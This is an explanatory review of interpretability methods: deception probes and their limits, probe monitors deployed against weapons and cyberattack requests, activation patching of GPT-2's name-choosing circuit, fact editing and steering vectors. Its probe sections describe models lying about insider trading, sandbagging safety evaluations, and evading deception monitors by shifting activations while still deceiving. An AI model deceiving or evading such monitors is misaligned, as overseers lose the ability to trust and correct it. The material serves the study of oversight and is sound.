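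Each training example pairs a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with one of two instructions, so none of the examples contains an actual lie. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers insert the statement as the model's answer and save the activations at each of its tokens except the last five. After "The blue whale is the", for example, the answer could still turn out true or false. Because the words are the same under both instructions, the probe can tell the examples apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations.

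The probe scores each token in a new answer and averages the results. If an answer's three tokens score 3, −1 and 4, the answer scores 2.

The researcher also has to choose a layer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which uses the same method, selects the layer where the probe best distinguishes honest from deceptive answers on a separate dataset. The choice may not matter much, since the layer accounted for 5.8% of the variation in performance when Natarajan and colleagues varied the training set-up on Llama 3.3 70B.

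Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on situations where the model deceives without being told to. In one, the model plays a trading bot that trades on inside information, and its manager then asks whether it had any. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, which is known as sandbagging. Logistic regression worked better than the difference of means or probes built on sparse autoencoder features, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

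### What the AUROC measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two deceptive answers score 5 and 3, and two honest ones score 4 and 1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

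The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but anyone who uses a probe as a monitor has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers above that threshold. Two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| How the scores overlap | AUROC | Deceptive answers caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
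|---|---|---|
| 4% of deceptive answers score below every honest one, and the rest score above every honest one | 0.96 | 96% |
| 4% of honest answers score above every deceptive one, and the rest score below every deceptive one | 0.96 | 0% |

Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be too high when deception is rare. If 1,000 of a million answers are deceptive, a probe that catches all of them also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one in eleven flagged answers is deceptive.

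### What the probe may have learned instead

The training examples differ in whether the model is told to play a deceptive person, so the probe may detect something about that role. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, varying the instructions, facts, tokens and layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They concluded that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement.

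The probe built with the original wording did not detect a single intent common to all deception. Its AUROC on Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.689 across ten datasets, ranging from 0.984 on straightforward lies the model was instructed to tell to 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The MASK result means that honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697, though the researchers found the best wording by trying many on the same data.

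In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds when the model departs from what its role calls for, even by telling the truth. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

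Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates honest answers from deceptive ones, although some of it may be specific to each dataset. The hard part is finding a direction that also works on kinds of deception not in the training data.

A truth probe can have an AUROC far below 0.5 because it tracks what the model should say instead of what is true, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true number is always the number the model should say, so a probe trained only on these conversations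 could be tracking either. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks what the model should say would score below 0.5 on the true number.

For a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth. This was an easy case because the prompt states the number outright. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

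The tests may also label role-play as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that the model in the insider-trading test may only be playing a dishonest trading bot, without trying to mislead its actual user. In a MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach, and it described the agent's posture and gaze between lines of dialogue, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written prompts like these, it often named AI safety researchers. A probe could do well on such tests by detecting role-play. Smith and colleagues accept that such a probe might also work on genuine deception, but they see no way to confirm this without examples that researchers can label with confidence.

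### Transfer to new data

Testing a probe on data unlike its training data can show that it has learned the wrong thing. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.1 8B with a probe trained on role-playing scenarios. The AUROC was 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting the probe to a selected part of the activation space raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the second version and 0.662 on sandbagging. These results and those on Gemma 2 9B are much weaker than the original results on Llama 3.3 70B, but they do not directly contradict the original results because both models are much smaller.

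A change of writing style can make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Google's Gemma 3 models had AUROCs above 0.998 on standard data, but these dropped sharply when the style changed, falling to chance on the largest model (27 billion parameters). Adding varied styles to the training data brought the AUROC on styles absent from training back up to 0.983 on that model and 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model, so much of the weakness came from narrow training data. More varied data helps with changes that a developer can anticipate, but a new kind of deception may be harder to anticipate than a new style.

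### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that transfers well may detect information that the model never uses. Naseem (2026) repeats this long-standing objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. GPT-2's circle of weekdays, discussed earlier, illustrates the problem.

A probe may also have learned to do the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity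 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 neurons can memorise almost any labelling, so its high accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though even they memorised a good deal.

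Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, which rewards pure memorisation.

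Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

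Control tasks cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* by adding probe directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how its behaviour changed. They scaled each direction so that adding it once moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

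For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour better, but the difference of means changed it more effectively. The two-number example suggests why this can happen. The weights (1, −1) detect the property well because they cancel the unrelated quantity n, but adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes its second number, which has nothing to do with the property. For sycophancy, however, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse, and they attribute this partly to the data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports cases where success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

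### Probes in deployed systems

A monitor can be useful without showing how the model works. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed to answer the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Monitoring with a separate 4-billion-parameter language model would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

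Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations throughout each conversation. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token does not trigger an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the conversation. The system combines both scores to decide whether to block it, so the probe can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

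In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations to the second model, and the two together flagged 0.05%. People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break through the combined system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes.

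Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One cause is averaging the probe's scores over all tokens. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. The average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt, which the probe flags, but about −0.99 in a 10,000-token prompt, which it misses.

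Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that take the highest score among the tokens, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. These probes are not strictly linear, because they first pass each activation through a small neural network. The best of them matched Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers referred the uncertain cases (about 8% of the total) to Flash, the error rate fell further, though the margins of error were wide. But the new designs did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts to the defence.

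Both companies' probes look for dangerous requests or conversations. These are easier to detect than deception because people can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful, but whether a response is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends.

### Training a model against a probe

A developer could also use a deception probe during training to penalise the answers it flags. The model can then avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by changing its activations while it continues to deceive. In the two-number example, moving the activation from (2.5, 4) to (1.9, 4) lowers its dot product with w from 5 to 3.8, below the threshold of 4. If later layers can get the same information from another direction, the model can keep behaving the same way.

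Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained models to evade probes. According to Jayabahu, they found that probes that judge each token separately were highly vulnerable, while probes that take the highest score across tokens, or a learned weighted average, remained effective. This suggests a probe's design affects how well it resists evasion, but it doesn't show that any design would withstand longer training or a more capable model.

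A probe can also fail after the model undergoes training that does not involve the probe. Jayabahu cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After this training, the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376 across four models, with wide variation. One possible explanation is that the models learned to hide their deception. The game with allies and rivals offers another, but Jayabahu did not test whether it applies here.

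Fitting a new probe after each change to the model can make such comparisons misleading. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B, fitting a separate probe to conversations with allies under each version. These probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted under a fifteenth version and reused unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Most of the apparent differences between the instructions therefore came from refitting the probe.

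## Activation patching and how GPT-2 picks the right name

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers use activation patching to test what the model does use. They replace an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measure how much the output changes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this method and several variants to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough to check every one.

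They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference is not affected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that makes every name more likely.

### Patching one activation

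Patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect. If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the answer becomes "John". The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still taken as "Mary" minus "John".
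3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with its stored clean value. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, position and head of interest.

The score for each activation is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further toward the wrong name.

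Patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching between it and an Italian translation locates those that handle the language.

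### Sufficient and necessary components

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a model needs both activations A and B to find the right name, restoring only A does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does nothing.

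Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover "Prize" because that value includes the head's contribution, but restoring only the head is not enough because the word at the second position is still wrong. A sufficiency test can therefore find a late component and miss the earlier ones it depends on. In contrast, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word would break the answer.

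### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise normal run, so it also tests whether the component is necessary. The main choice is what to put in the component's place. Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 on the clean prompt, 9 on the corrupted prompt and 10 on average.

| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 10 |
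| Resample ablation | 9 |

Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on, so the damage may have little to do with choosing a name. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer.

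Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it because it changes only what differs between the prompts and tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations. Researchers can apply any of these methods to anything from a whole layer down to a single direction.

### The circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven groups:

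| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
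| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name that they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes in training.

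The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more precise method. Ordinary patching of head A also changes every later component that reads from A, so it can't show whether A affects the output directly or through head B. Path patching measures only the direct effect of A on a chosen receiver. It replaces A's output with its value from another prompt, holds all other heads at their original values and records the input the receiver would then get. The model then runs again with only that input changed.

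The researchers used the final residual stream as the receiver and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference most. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the right name. To check that the heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of various names through each head's matrices and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

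The researchers then made the name movers the receivers, and this led them to the S-inhibition heads. These heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. To separate the signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences that reversed one or both of them:

| Signals reversed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 |
| Name | 1.77 |
| Position | −0.99 |
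| Both | −3.16 |

Reversing the position impaired the model's performance more than reversing the name. The information the heads pass on is therefore largely about position in the sentence. Path patching at an earlier stage of the circuit showed that this position information comes from the duplicate token and induction heads.

### Testing the circuit

One of Wang and colleagues' three tests for a circuit is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform like the whole model when mean ablation removes all other heads. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But the researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task without them.

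A complete circuit includes everything the model uses. If we remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, both should lose about the same amount of performance. If the model does much better than the circuit, it must have other components that do the same work as the removed heads. The circuit passed this test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

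Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. A backup head may appear useless while the name movers are working, so the researchers can remove some other heads before testing it. When they tested each head this way, removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness is not enough to validate a circuit. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, but removing whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness is also averaged over many sentences, so a circuit could match the model's average while making different mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore looks for circuits that reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

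If the circuit account is right and the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John hands over the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. These results support the view that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

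The number of heads in a circuit also depends on what question is being asked. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of heads sufficient for the task, using a threshold of 0.9. It found that GPT-2 small needs three heads, while five models of the same size, which shared a training recipe but used different random seeds, each need two. Such a set can be much smaller than the full circuit because late components already carry what earlier ones contributed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

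### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, including the eight backup name movers, compensated. An ablation experiment alone might therefore have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching avoids this problem by holding the other heads at their original values, so they cannot compensate.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the compensation is usually partial. In one earlier study, it replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation experiment could still detect the other 30%.

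*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this compensation is self-repair. One of its tests swaps the outputs of two name movers between paired prompts at seven strengths, from 0.25 to 4 times a full swap. A half-strength swap gives each head the average of its outputs on the two prompts, so it works like mean ablation for that pair, while a full swap is ordinary patching. Varying the strength can show whether the other heads respond to a missing component or to the size of the change.

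### Choosing the corruption and the metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tests how well different versions of patching rediscover the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John", scoring by logit difference found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version found all three. Changing the second "John" traces how the model works out which name to choose, while changing the first two names traces where it handles the names themselves.

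Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of some tokens, but this can put the model in a state that no real text produces. When Zhang and Nanda added noise, the share of the name movers' attention on the right name fell from 58% to 26%, and 21% went to the wrong name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas it recovered all of it when the corrupted prompt was a normal sentence. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words with similar ones whenever possible.

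Using the probability of the right name as the metric can hide components that lower it. In the corrupted runs, this probability was already only 0.03 on average, so no patch could reduce it by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers. They found both using the logit difference. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model may make the two names equally likely. In the earlier example, this would raise the logit difference from −1 to 0 and give a score of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

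Even a well-chosen metric evaluates a circuit only on the prompts that the researchers tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an IOI circuit for GPT-2 whose faithfulness was 0.07 on sentences with two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three. The score on two-person sentences was already poor, so the change of prompt is not the only problem. This circuit came from an approximate method and kept only 5% of the model's connections.

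A circuit's score can also depend on the values that replace the activations outside it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore searches for circuits that provably remain faithful across a range of replacement values.

### Attribution patching

The example sentence has 14 tokens, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 runs. Larger models have more heads, and each run takes more compute. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used patching on models with up to 8 billion parameters to show that sycophancy and lying rely on many of the same heads. The procedure was impractical on the researchers' hardware for models with 32 billion parameters or more.

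Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the slope of the metric:

estimated change in m = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation, m is the logit difference and ∂m/∂a is the list of slopes, which are how fast m changes with each number in a, measured in the corrupted run. If a is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 1) in the corrupted run, and the slopes are (0.5, 2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1. One backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train networks, gives the slopes for every activation, so the method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, no matter how many components there are.

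The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the corrupted value to the clean one. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways this assumption can hide important components. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. Suppose there are two positions, and the head's score for the first is 10 higher, so the first gets 99.995% of the attention. A patch that lowers the first position's score by 20 moves almost all the attention to the second. But the slope at the starting point is so small that attribution patching predicts a shift of less than 0.1%. *AtP* fixes this by recalculating the attention shares exactly and using slopes only for the later steps.

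The other problem occurs when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. If the true effects are 2 and −1 but the slopes give 2 and −2, the estimate is 0 instead of 1. *AtP* randomly blocks some paths during the backward pass, so the effects do not always cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead uses the quick estimate to screen components, flags doubtful cases and corrects them with a few exact measurements.

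Despite these errors, attribution patching does well in comparisons. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested ways of finding circuits on four tasks and five models, and found that attribution patching and methods that learn which components to switch off did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains in a competition based on the benchmark, from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable. The competition measured faithfulness across circuits of many sizes, so that no method could benefit from a single size that happened to suit it.

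Researchers now use such shortcuts on newer models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a gradient-based method to find circuits for telling living things from objects in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, it took the smallest circuit it found that scored at least 85% on the same formula as above. *MechRL* (2026) trained a system to remove connections from GPT-2 small. The system produced faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and also worked on one outside its training. Attribution graphs extend the approach from heads and layers to learned features.

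### Misleading results from patching a subspace

A head's output usually contains several kinds of information, so researchers often patch only its projection on one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the projections of activations A and B on it, patching from A into B gives

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction v can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't use v to represent the concept. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (−2, 0). The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for both prompts. Take v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The projections onto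 v are about 1.41 for A and −1.41 for B, so patching from A into B adds 2.83 × v ≈ (2, 2) to B's activation and gives (0, 2). The output changes because the second number is now 2, a value that neither prompt produces.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this problem in the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. The direction it found in one MLP layer appeared to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction that passed further tests of whether the model uses it, and they argue that patching subspaces of the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

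Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even reasonable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Both sides could be partly right, because the arithmetic shows that a successful patch is not proof, but it doesn't show how often a careful search goes wrong. In the part of MIB that tests methods for locating a concept within an activation, DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

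*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applied subspace interventions to the IOI task in six models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Changing the selected subspaces reversed the answer in every model, but changing only the difference-of-means direction reversed it partly in GPT-2 small and not in the others. In five of the models, removing the smallest subspace at only one position, either the repeated name or the last position, left performance well above chance, while removing the subspaces at both positions brought it close to chance. Testing only one position would therefore have underestimated the importance of each subspace.

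### Locating a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues, used a form of patching to look for where a model stores a fact, and then edited the model's weights to change the fact. The patching method, causal tracing, adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring back the answer "Seattle". The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token. The editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that the model gives a different answer. On average, ROME worked best in the same area, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

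The tracing result depends partly on the use of noise. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they replaced the subject with a similar one. Causal tracing also usually restores several adjacent layers at once, which made the peak larger than the sum of the individual layers' effects.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Knowing where tracing located a fact was therefore almost useless for deciding where to edit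 it.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the model has stored in others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, in which an edit like ROME's activates a path that the model doesn't normally use, just as patching the wrong subspace can. For Hase and colleagues, causal tracing can still show where activations carry information about a fact, but this is a different question from where a change to the weights would work best. *Weight Patching* (2026) tries to separate these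 questions by comparing a base model with a specialised version of it. It uses activation patching to find where information takes effect, and patches weights to find which ones produce it.

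## Steering vectors that change behaviour by adding a direction

Researchers can compute a steering vector once and then add it to a model's activations on any prompt. This makes it more widely usable than activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from pairs of short prompts, some only a word long.

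The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on "Love" and on "Hate". At one layer, they subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, scaled the result and added it to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most striking of three completions for such examples, but they also tested the method more systematically. Adding a vector for weddings at layer 6 raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

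Turner and colleagues tested whether steering only adds an extra word to the prompt, using a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm". They normally took this vector from layer 20 and added it at the same layer. When they instead added the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20, the completions were hardly angrier than usual. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the first 20 layers compute from the words.

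### Adding and removing a direction

If h is the activation and v the steering vector, the operation is

steered h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Researchers have to choose the layer, the token positions and α, and a vector that works with one set of choices can fail with another.

Turner and colleagues found that the love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. They added their vectors at the start of the prompt, though adding them at later positions had a stronger effect. Changing the very last position reliably broke the model's syntax. The choice of contrast also mattered. Subtracting a blank space from "Love" produced a vector that failed in one example at layer 10, perhaps because the difference also contained whatever distinguishes a word from a blank.

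Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. For a direction r of length 1, it subtracts the activation's projection on r:

ablated h = h − (h·r)r

Let the activation be h = (3, 1) and the direction be r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h on r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has zero projection on r. Adding 2r to the original activation instead gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6. A later layer can add the direction back to the residual stream, so keeping it out requires repeating the ablation at later layers.

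Unlike ablation, addition doesn't bring every activation to the same projection. If a second activation has a projection of −1, adding 2r raises it only to 1. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of simple addition, because the final behaviour depends partly on how much of that behaviour was already present. Ablating r before adding 2r would give both activations a projection of 2.

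### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

A vector computed from one pair of prompts can pick up accidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs to reduce this noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. In one example, the question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, and the prompts end with "A" for yes and "B" for no.

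The researchers took the activation at the answer letter in each prompt. They subtracted the activation for the opposite behaviour from the activation for the target behaviour and averaged the differences, which gives a difference of means.

The letters also affect the activations, so the answer showing the target behaviour should be "A" in half of the questions and "B" in the other half. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for "A" and −1 for "B", and the second is 1 for the target behaviour and −1 for its opposite. When the target answer is "A", subtracting the opposite answer's activation from the target's gives (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). When it is "B", the result is (−1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−2, 2). The average of these two differences is (0, 2), which contains only the effect of the behaviour.

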